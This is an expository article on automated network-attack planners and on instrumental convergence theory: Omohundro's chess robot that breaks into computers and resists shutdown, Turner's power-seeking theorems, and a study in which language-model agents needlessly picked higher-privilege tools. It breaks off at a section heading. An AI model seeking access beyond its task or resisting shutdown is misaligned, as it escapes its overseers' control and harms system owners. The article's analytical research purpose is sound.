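# Automated attack planning and access as an instrumental subgoal

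## Access, credentials and instrumental subgoals

Automated attack planning uses computer programs to work out how an intruder could get into a network. Many of these programs also carry out the attack. Researchers have built them since the late 1990s, mostly to help network owners find weaknesses before criminals do. Early programs searched through catalogues of known attack steps. Many of the newest are language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line, so they can act over many steps.

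These programs also bear on an older question in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), which is whether a system with some quite different goal will seek control of computers and accounts because such control is useful for almost anything. Theorists have mostly argued about this using imaginary machines. Attack programs are real systems, and their designers usually recorded the goal, what the program could do and what it did.

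### One file on an office network

Suppose an accounts department keeps a payroll file on a server that accepts connections only from the department's own computers. A security tester starts a program on the laptop at the reception desk and gives it one goal, to read the payroll file. The laptop cannot connect to the server, so the program first has to gain control of a computer in the accounts department and connect from there. The tester never mentioned that computer, and controlling it is useful only as a way to reach the file.

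The program needs access, which is the ability to read from, run programs on or control a computer, an account or a network. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines access more loosely, to cover the ability to use any resource of an information system. The degree of access is called privilege, which is how much an account or program may do on a machine. The receptionist's account can open the shared calendar but cannot install software, while an administrator's account can do nearly everything.

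One of the two main ways to gain access is to use a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a computer system. NIST's *credential* page lists several official definitions, the plainest being "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". A stolen credential usually works as well as one held legitimately. If the program on the reception laptop finds the accounts clerk's password, it can log in as the clerk without any software malfunctioning. The same password may also open other machines, which makes it useful beyond the current step.

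The other way is an exploit, an input or program that uses a software flaw to gain something the software should not allow. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013), a doctoral thesis on planning programs for security tests, describes the usual sequence. An attacker gathers information about the network, uses an exploit to get onto one machine, explores it, and tries to raise the privilege obtained there. The attacker then pivots, which means using the controlled machine as the starting point for reaching another, and repeats the process from there. Sarraute calls the division into steps arbitrary, and a good planner may well mix them.

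Pivoting is routine in real intrusions. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders often have to find their target and then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. They may install their own tools to do this, or they may use legitimate credentials with the network's own software, which can be harder to notice.

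### Why organisations attack their own networks

A penetration test is a controlled attack on a network with the owner's permission. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains that a simple scan for known flaws is not enough, because a scanner treats each flaw on its own, and several flaws that each look minor may together let an intruder get far into the network. Testers look for those combinations. NIST calls the work labour-intensive and warns that it takes great expertise to limit the risk to the target systems, since a test can damage or disable them.

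In 2001, companies and volunteers began to build penetration-testing frameworks, which are toolkits that can launch real exploits. As the toolkits grew, users found it hard to know which modules to run and in what order. Sarraute, who was working at the research centre of a company that sold one of these toolkits, states in the thesis that the original aim was to make the product easier to use. A planner chooses the exploits for the user, so non-experts can run a test. It can also favour attacks that are quick, reliable or unlikely to trip an alarm. Because a program can repeat the same test, an organisation can measure whether its security is improving.

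Sarraute remarks in passing that testers use basically the same tools and methods as unauthorised attackers. The techniques a program used are therefore weak evidence of whether it misbehaved. To judge that, one has to know its goal and what it had permission to do.

### Instrumental subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues only because it helps reach another goal. Control of the accounts computer is an instrumental subgoal of the program on the reception laptop. If the payroll file were already on the laptop, controlling the accounts computer would not help the program.

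In Sarraute's model, each action has requirements, things the attacker must have before the action can run. The planner links actions to requirements until it has a path from the starting point to the goal. A diagram of these links is called an attack graph. The search itself produces the subgoals, so the term "instrumental subgoal" implies nothing about wishes or feelings.

The claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals is usually traced to two authors. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own workings. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a March 2008 talk, gives the example of a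 robot built to play chess, which would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would break into other people's computers because their computing power could improve its chess.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom credits Omohundro but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves a great many human goals.

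Access to computers looks like a strong candidate for such a convergent means, since it can bring computing power, information and money. But the original argument is a thought experiment about an idealised agent. Omohundro's robot breaks into computers because its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, counts only winning at chess, so nothing weighs against the break-in. Bostrom adds that the incentive to acquire resources depends on what the agent must give up to get them. Even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, if it didn't have to sacrifice anything that mattered to it. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may often find that doing so isn't worth the effort.

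Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in Bostrom's statement itself. It contains two claims, which Thorstad names Goal Realization (certain means would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to go after those means), and it treats the first as a reason to believe the second. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat kinder to the thesis. His formal analysis finds "at least an element of truth" in it but doubts how much it can predict, because one often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent is after. (Other formal results try to pin down when power, or a particular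 intermediate step, is worth having.)

Thorstad's distinction seems right, and it applies easily to networks. An administrator's password helps with most things one might do on a network, but whether a given program will try to get it is an empirical question about that program. Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A program that picks up a spare password is weak evidence for or against that claim.

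### Assigned, required and optional access

Even the factual question is easy to get wrong, because a program can end up in control of a machine for three different reasons.

Access is assigned when the designer's goal, instruction or reward names it directly. One of Sarraute's examples is a goal to install agents (small programs through which the tester operates a machine remotely) on as many machines as the program can within a given block of network addresses. If a planner takes over forty machines under this goal, control of those machines is the goal itself, so it is not instrumental.

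Access is required if every available route to the goal passes through it, as with the accounts computer in the payroll example. Access is optional if it may help with the goal but the system could reach the goal without it. Suppose instead that the tester had given the program a password for the payroll server and that the server accepted connections from the reception desk. The program could then read the file at once. If it also collected the administrator's password, perhaps in case the first password stopped working, that access would be optional. The break-ins by Omohundro's chess robot also gain optional access, because the robot can already play chess on the computer it has.

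Required and optional access are both instrumental, but only optional access shows a system acquiring more than its goal requires. If a planner takes over ten machines to reach a database and no shorter route existed, the number of machines mostly reflects the layout of the network and is very little evidence of a tendency to accumulate control.

Security engineers have long drawn a similar line with the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026) states the principle as using only the privileges necessary to complete the job, and adds that systems rarely achieve this in practice. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) applies the principle to the behaviour of language-model agents. It uses "excess authority" to describe any action that uses more authority than the "reasonably sufficient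 minimum" for the task, even if the agent's final answer is correct. Separating required from optional access sometimes takes judgement, because a route that needs less authority but would take a month is hardly a reasonable alternative.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured optional access directly. They wrote 544 simulated office and technical tasks and gave the agent six tools for each, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every one of the six could do the job alone. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, emails and files included. At each step, let $U$ be the set of adequate tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and $p(t)$ the privilege level of a tool $t$.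 The choice of a tool $t_h$ counts as over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U \ \text{ with } \ p(t_\ell) < p(t_h),$$

in other words, if an adequate tool with less privilege was still there to try.

Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail occasionally for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a dropped connection. These failures made the models much more likely to use higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two, when it still had a third lower-privilege tool to try.

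Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failure erodes an agent's confidence in the weaker tools. This explanation is a guess, because they counted the agents' choices but did not examine the models' internals. Their tasks also gave the agents the powerful tools directly. Using access that is already available is less serious than seeking it out, and some of these choices may be carelessness. Still, the study shows that current agents take access they don't need, and that how much they take depends heavily on the model and on how smoothly the work is going.

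### Scope

A system's need for access is separate from its permission to take it. Scope is the set of machines, accounts and methods that a system may use. In a professional penetration test, both sides agree on the scope beforehand in a document called the rules of engagement. NIST's template for this document covers the systems open to testing, an "exclude list" of systems that testers must not touch, the tools and activities that the owner allows, and the places from which testers may work. The test team's leader and the organisation's senior management sign the document.

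Whether a task requires access doesn't determine whether that access is within scope. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the agents had permission to use all six tools, so even their optional access was within scope. But if the accounts computer in the payroll example is on the exclude list, the only route to the file runs through a machine the program may not touch, and the program should stop and report that it can't reach the goal. This is probably the hardest situation for a system rewarded for finishing tasks.

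Two questions therefore apply to every system from Core Security's planner to the agents of 2026: whether the access it took was assigned, required or optional, and whether it was within scope. The scope is usually easy to establish for the early planners, because their designers supplied the list of machines and actions. It is harder to establish for language-model agents, which often work with a user's own credentials and without a signed document that sets the scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that connects to a user's code repositories with a common type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A user who asks for a small correction in one repository has hardly agreed to changes in all the others, even though the token would allow them.

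## When theory says access is worth acquiring

Two fields have theories about when access helps a system reach its goal. Research on automated planning provides an exact test of whether a particular goal requires a particular piece of access. Theorists in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards, have instead studied which positions are useful on average across many goals. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

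### Landmarks

Planning researchers describe the world as a set of facts, such as "the program controls the accounts computer". Each action has preconditions (the requirements in Sarraute's model), a list of facts it makes true, and a list of facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the facts that make up the goal.

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point during every plan. Let $I$ be the facts at the start and $\mathrm{Result}(I,\langle a_1,\dots,a_i\rangle)$ the facts that hold after the first $i$ actions. Then $L$ is a landmark if

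$$\text{for every plan } \langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle \text{ there is an } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n \text{ with } L\in \mathrm{Result}(I,\langle a_1,\dots,a_i\rangle).$$

Control of the accounts computer is a landmark in the payroll example because the server accepts no connection from the reception desk. Landmarks usually arise from a shared precondition, meaning that every action that achieves some later necessary fact requires the same earlier fact. A simple test for any fact that does not hold at the start is to remove every action that would make it true. If no plan remains, the fact is a landmark.

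Facts that hold at the start and facts in the goal are trivially landmarks. Required access is therefore defined as a landmark that the system lacks at the start and that the goal does not name. If the goal names the access, it counts as assigned instead.

Under this definition, every fact is a landmark if a task has no plan, because no plan exists to serve as a counterexample. If the tester forbids use of the accounts computer and an analyst deletes the forbidden actions from the model, the payroll file becomes unreachable and the label "landmark" is meaningless. It is better to find the landmarks with the forbidden actions left in and check the scope separately.

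The definition is also stricter than the everyday sense of needing something, because a machine is not a landmark if any plan avoids it, however slow that plan is. An analyst who wants the everyday sense can count only the plans that finish within some time limit. Often an attacker needs one of two machines, but either will do. Planning researchers call this a disjunctive landmark, and *The LAMA Planner* (2014) credits Porteous and Cresswell with finding such landmarks automatically in 2002.

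Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every planning task. Programs usually look for landmarks in a simplified task where actions never make anything false. This simplification loses information, as *Relevance Score* (2024) notes, and allows action sequences that are impossible in the original task. The landmarks a program finds this way are genuine, but it may miss others.

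According to *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015), models of network attacks commonly assume that an attacker never loses access once it is gained. Under that assumption, the simplification changes nothing. If the model also consists only of hops from one machine to the next and has a single target, a landmark is a machine that lies on every path to the target.

Some planners use landmarks as explicit subgoals. Hoffmann and colleagues put existing planners inside a control loop that gave them landmarks as intermediate goals. Across eight test domains, this consistently sped up two versions of one planner, sometimes dramatically, and sped up another planner in about half the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer. A planner can therefore have access as an explicit subgoal simply because an engineer found that this speeds up the search.

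### A gateway and three shortcuts

Suppose a program starts at S and can move to A or B. Only B leads to C, D and E. The program can stop anywhere except S, and it cannot go back. The letters could be machines, with B as a gateway to a part of the network that S cannot contact.

A program must take control of B before it can reach three of the four other places. A program sent to C and one sent to E have different goals, but both will take control of B first, so someone who saw only their opening moves might think B was the goal of both.

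If direct links are added from S to C, D and E, B is not necessary for any of the four, even though B itself is unchanged and still leads to the same three machines. Whether access is required depends on the whole network and on where the program starts, so it can't be determined from a list of the machines a program took over.

### POWER

An administrator's password seems valuable even to someone who has no use for it yet. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, tried to make this sort of value precise. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define

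$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

POWER is how well the agent could do from its current state $s$, averaged over the goals it might have. Each goal is represented by a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Near 0, only the next step matters, and near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't control that reward. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The fraction in front keeps the result finite, since totals grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

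Suppose the reward at each place in the graph without shortcuts is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent at A can collect only A's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent at B can settle in whichever of B, C, D and E has the highest reward, which averages 4/5. These averages are the POWER values of A and B at every discount rate. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, moving to B is the best first move for about 80% of these random reward assignments.

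The theorem itself needs no such assumption about random numbers. It compares two actions at a fork under two conditions:

- **Symmetry.** One can relabel states, swapping some of them in pairs, so that every course open to the agent after the lesser action becomes a course open to it after the greater one. Turner and colleagues then say that the greater side "contains a copy" of the lesser. In the graph, swapping A and B does this, because staying at B mirrors staying at A and B offers three more places besides.
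- **Separate entrances.** The agent can get to the states behind the fork only by taking one of the two actions.

Given both, Turner and colleagues prove that the greater action tends to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the greater action as favour the lesser. Each permutation keeps the same reward values but assigns them to different states. For example, a reward of 1 at A and 0 everywhere else has six permutations, one for each state in the graph. Four favour moving to B, one favours A, and the one that puts the reward at S is a tie.

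For agents that maximise long-run average reward, a related theorem depends only on where the agent can end up. A shut-down agent stays in one state permanently, so most reward functions, in this sense, favour avoiding shutdown if the agent can reach at least two other states where it could remain. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, where optimal play still tends to avoid the ghosts when arbitrary rewards replace the usual score.

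With the shortcuts added, the second condition fails, because the agent can get to C without going through B. B's POWER is still 4/5, against 1/2 for C, so moving to B still counts as seeking POWER. But a sensible agent goes straight to whichever place has the highest reward. Moving to B is best only for the 20% of random goals that reward B most, the same share as for every other place, so B no longer has any instrumental value. Turner and colleagues warn of something similar in an appendix, with an environment where the move towards more POWER is optimal only a third of the time.

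The condition about entrances is much like a landmark. The theorem predicts that agents will head for a gateway if the places behind it can't be reached any other way. It gives no reason to expect an agent to collect a password that grants only access it already has.

### Optimal agents and trained ones

The theorem describes optimal policies, but real systems are trained, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not in general optimise their reward at all, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies that caution to the power-seeking theorems. An optimal policy also exploits options that no real system would find. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to places that add to its POWER, and it would almost never find either.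 Turner and colleagues sketch a version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent can come up with. This seems the more sensible measure for attack programs, because a stolen key is little use to a program that can't work out what the key opens.

The first reply to this objection drops the assumption that the system is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn. Their result depends on whether changing the objective can redirect the system's choice. If more such changes lead towards the options that one action opens up than away from them, most versions of the objective will lead the system to take that action.

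That still leaves a gap, because training does not pick objectives at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close it. They assume the agent learns some goal and consider every goal under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. One of their examples is an agent trained on a video game in which a coin is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When testers move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

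The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. For any learned goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting makes it prefer to carry on. Since the agent saw neither state in training, the swapped goal fits the training record equally well. If $n$ states can serve in the swap, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% with nine such states.

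The proof assumes that training picks uniformly at random from the compatible goals. It also needs non-negative rewards, a high discount rate, and a new situation from which the agent can reach nothing it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. *The Veto Variable* contends that the argument only replaces one idealisation, optimal behaviour, with another, compatibility with training, which seems fair. The novelty condition also fits many attack agents poorly, since a network that is new to the agent usually resembles others it has met. Still, the result gives a reason not to infer from good behaviour in training that a system will behave well when it comes across a kind of access it has never had.

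### Which goals to count

Each of these results involves a count or average over possible goals, and several philosophers have argued that the conclusions depend mostly on how one counts those goals.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Over a series of choices, Sia is weakly biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

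The bias towards more choices can also favour risk over safety. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, a Sia that settles on a whole plan in advance will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. A bias towards an option also need not make that option likely. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

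Gallow lets Sia care about how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up, whereas the calculation for the graph above counted only places. With the shortcuts in place, there are eight complete routes, and four of them begin with B. If every route gets its own independent random value, moving to B is best half the time, compared with 20% when counting only places, even though B is never needed to get anywhere else. The sceptic's way of counting therefore produces more pointless detours, but the change supports the sceptic's larger point that the result depends heavily on the assumed spread of goals.

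For a planner with a fixed target, counting the places it can reach is clearly more accurate than counting the routes it can take. A penetration tester who wants the payroll file cares about the route only because of time, noise and permission. A language-model agent may well favor some routes over others for their own sake, but not at random, because its developers presumably trained it to avoid breaking into systems.

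Thorstad argues that counting permutations of an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would put one of the crimes first, but that is almost no evidence about whether a decently brought-up person will commit any of them. Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to change. If the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large enough set of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as the same, but if so, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. The same problem arises on a network, where a modeller can describe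 a server as one state or as a thousand.

The objection is a strong reason not to use the theorem to forecast how a particular trained system will behave. It weakens the informal argument less, because that argument does not count permutations. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects incentives towards power to arise by default in systems that plan with strategic awareness towards problematic objectives, because power is useful for pursuing objectives. Carlsmith allows that training such behaviour away may not be very hard if developers try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is more pessimistic about training. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and that training would then reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well.

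Tarsney also assumes random goals but otherwise assumes less. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every gamble over outcomes that the other offers, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of gambles extends the smaller one in every direction, as it might with extra money or computing power, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position and will even take some small risk to get it.

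Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and in those cases the ranking fails. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that mainly wants to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

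The exception is a position close to absolute power, from which the agent can bring about nearly any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek such a position, unless it is already doing well by that goal or the attempt would set that goal back a great deal. Inside a small test network, an administrator's credential that opens every machine is about as close to this as a real system gets, so it is a better candidate for a convergent subgoal than a password for one more server.

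### What the two accounts predict

Let $V_1$ be the best score that a system can expect if it goes after some access, allowing for the chance of failure, and $V_0$ the best it can expect if it leaves the access alone. Let $c$ be the cost of the attempt as the system itself scores it, including time, the risk of someone cutting it off, and any penalty for breaking rules. A system that maximises its score goes after the access if

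$$V_1-V_0>c.$$

If access is a landmark, the system can't complete the task without it, so $V_0$ is the score for failing. The gap is then as large as possible, and any competent system should acquire the access unless $c$ exceeds the value of success. This is easy to test, because the system should stop acquiring the access once it has a direct route to the goal.

Optional access needs more explanation, since a single known goal with a cheap direct route gives no reason to acquire anything else. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which would only cause a delay by stopping to gather resources. The convergence argument, with the repairs its critics have forced on it, predicts optional access under these conditions:

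1. The system does not yet know what it will need, or its training rewarded it across many different targets, so that a habit of collecting access paid off on average. (Missing information is a reason of its own to keep routes open.)
2. The access opens things that the system could not get as cheaply in another way. A second password for the same machine should attract little interest unless the first may stop working.
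3. The cost $c$ is small. An action limit, a penalty for noise or a learned aversion to breaking in should each reduce the behaviour.
4. Enough steps remain for the access to pay off, and the system gives weight to later rewards.
5. The system can recognise what the access opens and can make use of it.

If Krakovna and Kramar are right about training, a system's restraint should also be least reliable in situations unlike any it has encountered. If a system collected spare credentials when it had one known target, an easy direct route and a real penalty for each attempt, neither account would explain the behavior. It would more likely be a habit left over from training.

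## Core Security's attack planner

Core Security Technologies sold penetration-testing software and ran a research laboratory in Buenos Aires. In 2010 the company began using a planner in its main product, Core Impact. It kept the product's design confidential, but its researchers published the planning model, an example plan and timings, so readers can check what the planner took over and why. The model builds on about a decade of research into attack graphs.

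### From attack graphs to planning

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed a program that would draw attack graphs automatically. It would need a library of generic attack steps with their conditions, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. Each node in the graph is a stage of an attack, such as control of a certain machine with a certain privilege. Each edge is a single action, weighted by its chance of success, duration or effort. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find the low-weight paths, which are the attacks that are likeliest to succeed, quickest or easiest, depending on the weight used. A path may also join pieces of several known attacks into a new one.

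The graph's size was a problem from the start. Phillips and Swiler warned that a node for every possible set of machines would be impossible even on small systems. A system of twenty machines has more than a million such sets.

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, built attack graphs with model checking, a technique that explores every state a modelled system can reach. Security teams had been drawing the graphs by hand, which became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. The program removed that manual work, but its running time still rose steeply as the networks grew. According to Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, it took 5 seconds on a network of four machines, but two or three hours (the review gives both figures) with a fifth machine and a few more software flaws.

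Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided most of this growth in another 2002 paper by assuming monotonicity, which means an attacker never loses anything once gained. A program can then keep one list of what the attacker has and add to it until nothing more is possible, instead of storing every combination of facts. With $n$ possible facts, the list can grow at most $n$ times. Lippmann and Ingols rated this the best research algorithm so far in their review, although its inventors expected it to handle only "tens or hundreds of hosts". The reviewers found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines.

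Hoffmann points out that Ammann and colleagues had in effect reinvented a technique from AI planning. Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) deliberately applied AI planning to computer security in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*. They described a simple but realistic web-based document system to a general-purpose planner, which found sequences of steps leading to an attacker's goal. Their attackers were insiders, who could, for example, look over a colleague's shoulder. A companion paper, *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (Harp, Gohde and colleagues, 2005), reports generating attack graphs for a system of this kind in five seconds or less, about ten times faster than earlier automated methods. The 2008 International Planning Competition included a test domain based on this work.

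### What goes into the model and what comes out

Core Security's researchers wanted plans that an outside attacker could run on real machines. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013), first presented at a 2010 workshop, describes their model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that many planners can read. A PDDL task has a domain file, which lists the actions and the kinds of facts they involve, and a problem file, which lists the particular machines, the initial facts and the goal.

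A translation program writes both files. It takes the actions from the exploits in the penetration-testing tool and the starting facts from the tool's record of the current test, which covers the machines found so far and their operating systems, open ports and running services. Such tools usually have incomplete information about the network, so the program also needs separate data on which machines can connect to each other. The goal is usually control of one particular machine.

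Each exploit becomes an action with three sorts of precondition:

- The attacker already controls the source machine, from which the exploit will run.
- The target runs a particular version of an operating system and a particular service.
- The source machine can connect to that service.

The action's main effect is to put one of the tester's agents on the target, with ordinary or high privilege depending on the exploit. It also adds the exploit's average running time to a total that the planner is instructed to keep low. A few other actions do bookkeeping. One establishes that a controlled machine can connect to another on the same network, and another marks any machine with an agent as controlled.

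Whether an exploit works depends on the software version, so the model contains a separate action for each operating system that an exploit supports. In March 2010 the tool had about 700 exploits. Almost 300 of them worked remotely and went into the model, where they became about 1,800 actions in a file of up to 28,000 lines.

The published facts don't include passwords or keys. The planner gains access only through exploits, so it could not collect credentials even on a network where they would be useful.

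The planner outputs an ordered list of actions, which the penetration-testing tool then carries out on the real network. The plan reaches its goal only if every action succeeds, and Lucangeli Obes and colleagues note that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. They tried two planners, Metric-FF and SGPlan. SGPlan splits a task into smaller ones and solves those with a modified version of Metric-FF. Both planners look for one path that works, exploring only part of the attack graph rather than building all of it.

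### Four pivots and five exploits

The paper's example plan has a single goal, to control one machine deep inside a network. The plan starts on the tester's computer, which connects to a first machine and takes it over through a flaw in a web application. That machine becomes the base for the next attack. After four pivots, the program connects to the target and takes it over with the fifth exploit. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues print only the first and last hops of the 19-step plan, but much of the middle can be inferred from the totals.

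Control of the final machine is assigned access, because the goal names it. The other four machines, which the goal does not name, are in the plan because each exploit requires control of a source machine on the same network as its target. If the tester deleted any of the first four takeovers, the remaining steps could not run. The plan includes no spare machines, since its five exploits take over only the target and the four intermediate machines needed for the four pivots.

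The four machines are therefore necessary to this plan, but this doesn't show that every plan needs them. The example network resembles the ones used for the timing tests. In the test network for long attacks, routers separate the attacker from the target, and each subnetwork in between holds a small number of machines. An attacker can't skip a subnetwork in such a layout and so needs a foothold in each. The particular machine may matter less, since a neighbour with the same flaw would work equally well. Every plan therefore probably needs access to one machine from each group (a disjunctive landmark), and the planner chooses within the group based on running time or search order.

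### How far the planner scaled

The researchers timed the planners on simulated networks of Windows and Linux desktops and servers, varying one quantity at a time. They ran the tests on an ordinary desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The tests went up to about 1,800 actions, but the timings below are all for 1,600. The figure for 480 machines comes from the paper, and the others come from the slides for the workshop talk, *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucángeli Obes and Sarraute, 2010).

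| Quantity varied | Other settings | Result | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in the network | 1,600 actions, 1 pivot | 480 machines in 25 seconds | SGPlan |
| Pivots needed | 1,600 actions, 120 machines | 20 pivots in 1.45 seconds | SGPlan |
| Actions available | 200 machines, 1 pivot | 1,600 actions in 2.75 seconds | SGPlan |
| Machines named in the goal | 1,600 actions, 200 machines, 1 pivot for each machine taken over | 100 machines in 5.5 seconds | Metric-FF |

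This was a large advance on the 20-machine limit of earlier work. The comparison somewhat overstates the planners' advantage, because many of the earlier programs tried to map every possible attack, while a planner can stop after finding one.

The planner handled long chains of access easily. Memory use stayed constant up to 20 pivots, where the plan had more than 60 steps, and running time rose slowly. The difficulty of planning long chains would therefore not explain why a planner sought only short ones.

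The test with 100 targets involved by far the most machines, since the planner had to take over half of the network. It is also the least informative about instrumental subgoals, because the goal included all 100 machines.

### Hoffmann's five assumptions

In 2015 Hoffmann, who wrote Metric-FF and advised Core Security on its planner, set out five simplifying assumptions in the model:

1. The planner has a correct map of the network's connections.
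2. It has correct information about the software on every machine.
3. No action changes the connections or the software.
4. Actions are monotonic, so the attacker never loses access.
5. Every action is a hop, in which control of one machine leads to control of another.

The fifth assumption implies the third and fourth, but Hoffmann lists them separately because other models keep some and drop the rest. The assumption about software is unrealistic even for the network's owner, since nobody can keep track of what every user installs. In practice, Core Impact scans the network first and passes the most plausible description to the planner. Hoffmann is less concerned about the third assumption. A real attacker may change a machine's settings to make another exploit possible, but this is not the most common pattern, and a modeller can represent it by treating each configuration as a separate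 machine.

The published accounts disagree about monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker's actions never remove access. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues say they do not need the assumption, unlike a rival attack-graph project that relied on it and therefore could not represent a failed exploit crashing its target. Hoffmann examined the same model and found that its actions only add access. The published examples support Hoffmann's finding, since a successful exploit adds an agent and some running time, and no action removes anything. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues were right that their planners could have handled actions that remove access, but they don't appear to have written any.

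Hoffmann considers monotonicity a sensible simplification. An intruder who has obtained a password or control of a machine usually keeps it unless someone notices the attack, in which case the whole attack is probably over. Crashes are an exception, and owners also change passwords and restart machines for reasons unrelated to any attack.

The model leaves out two of the most natural reasons to acquire optional access. An attacker in the model can never lose control of a machine, so a second way into it is worthless. The planner also has a complete map, so it gains nothing by taking over a machine just to find out what lies beyond it.

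### Attack planning as a shortest path

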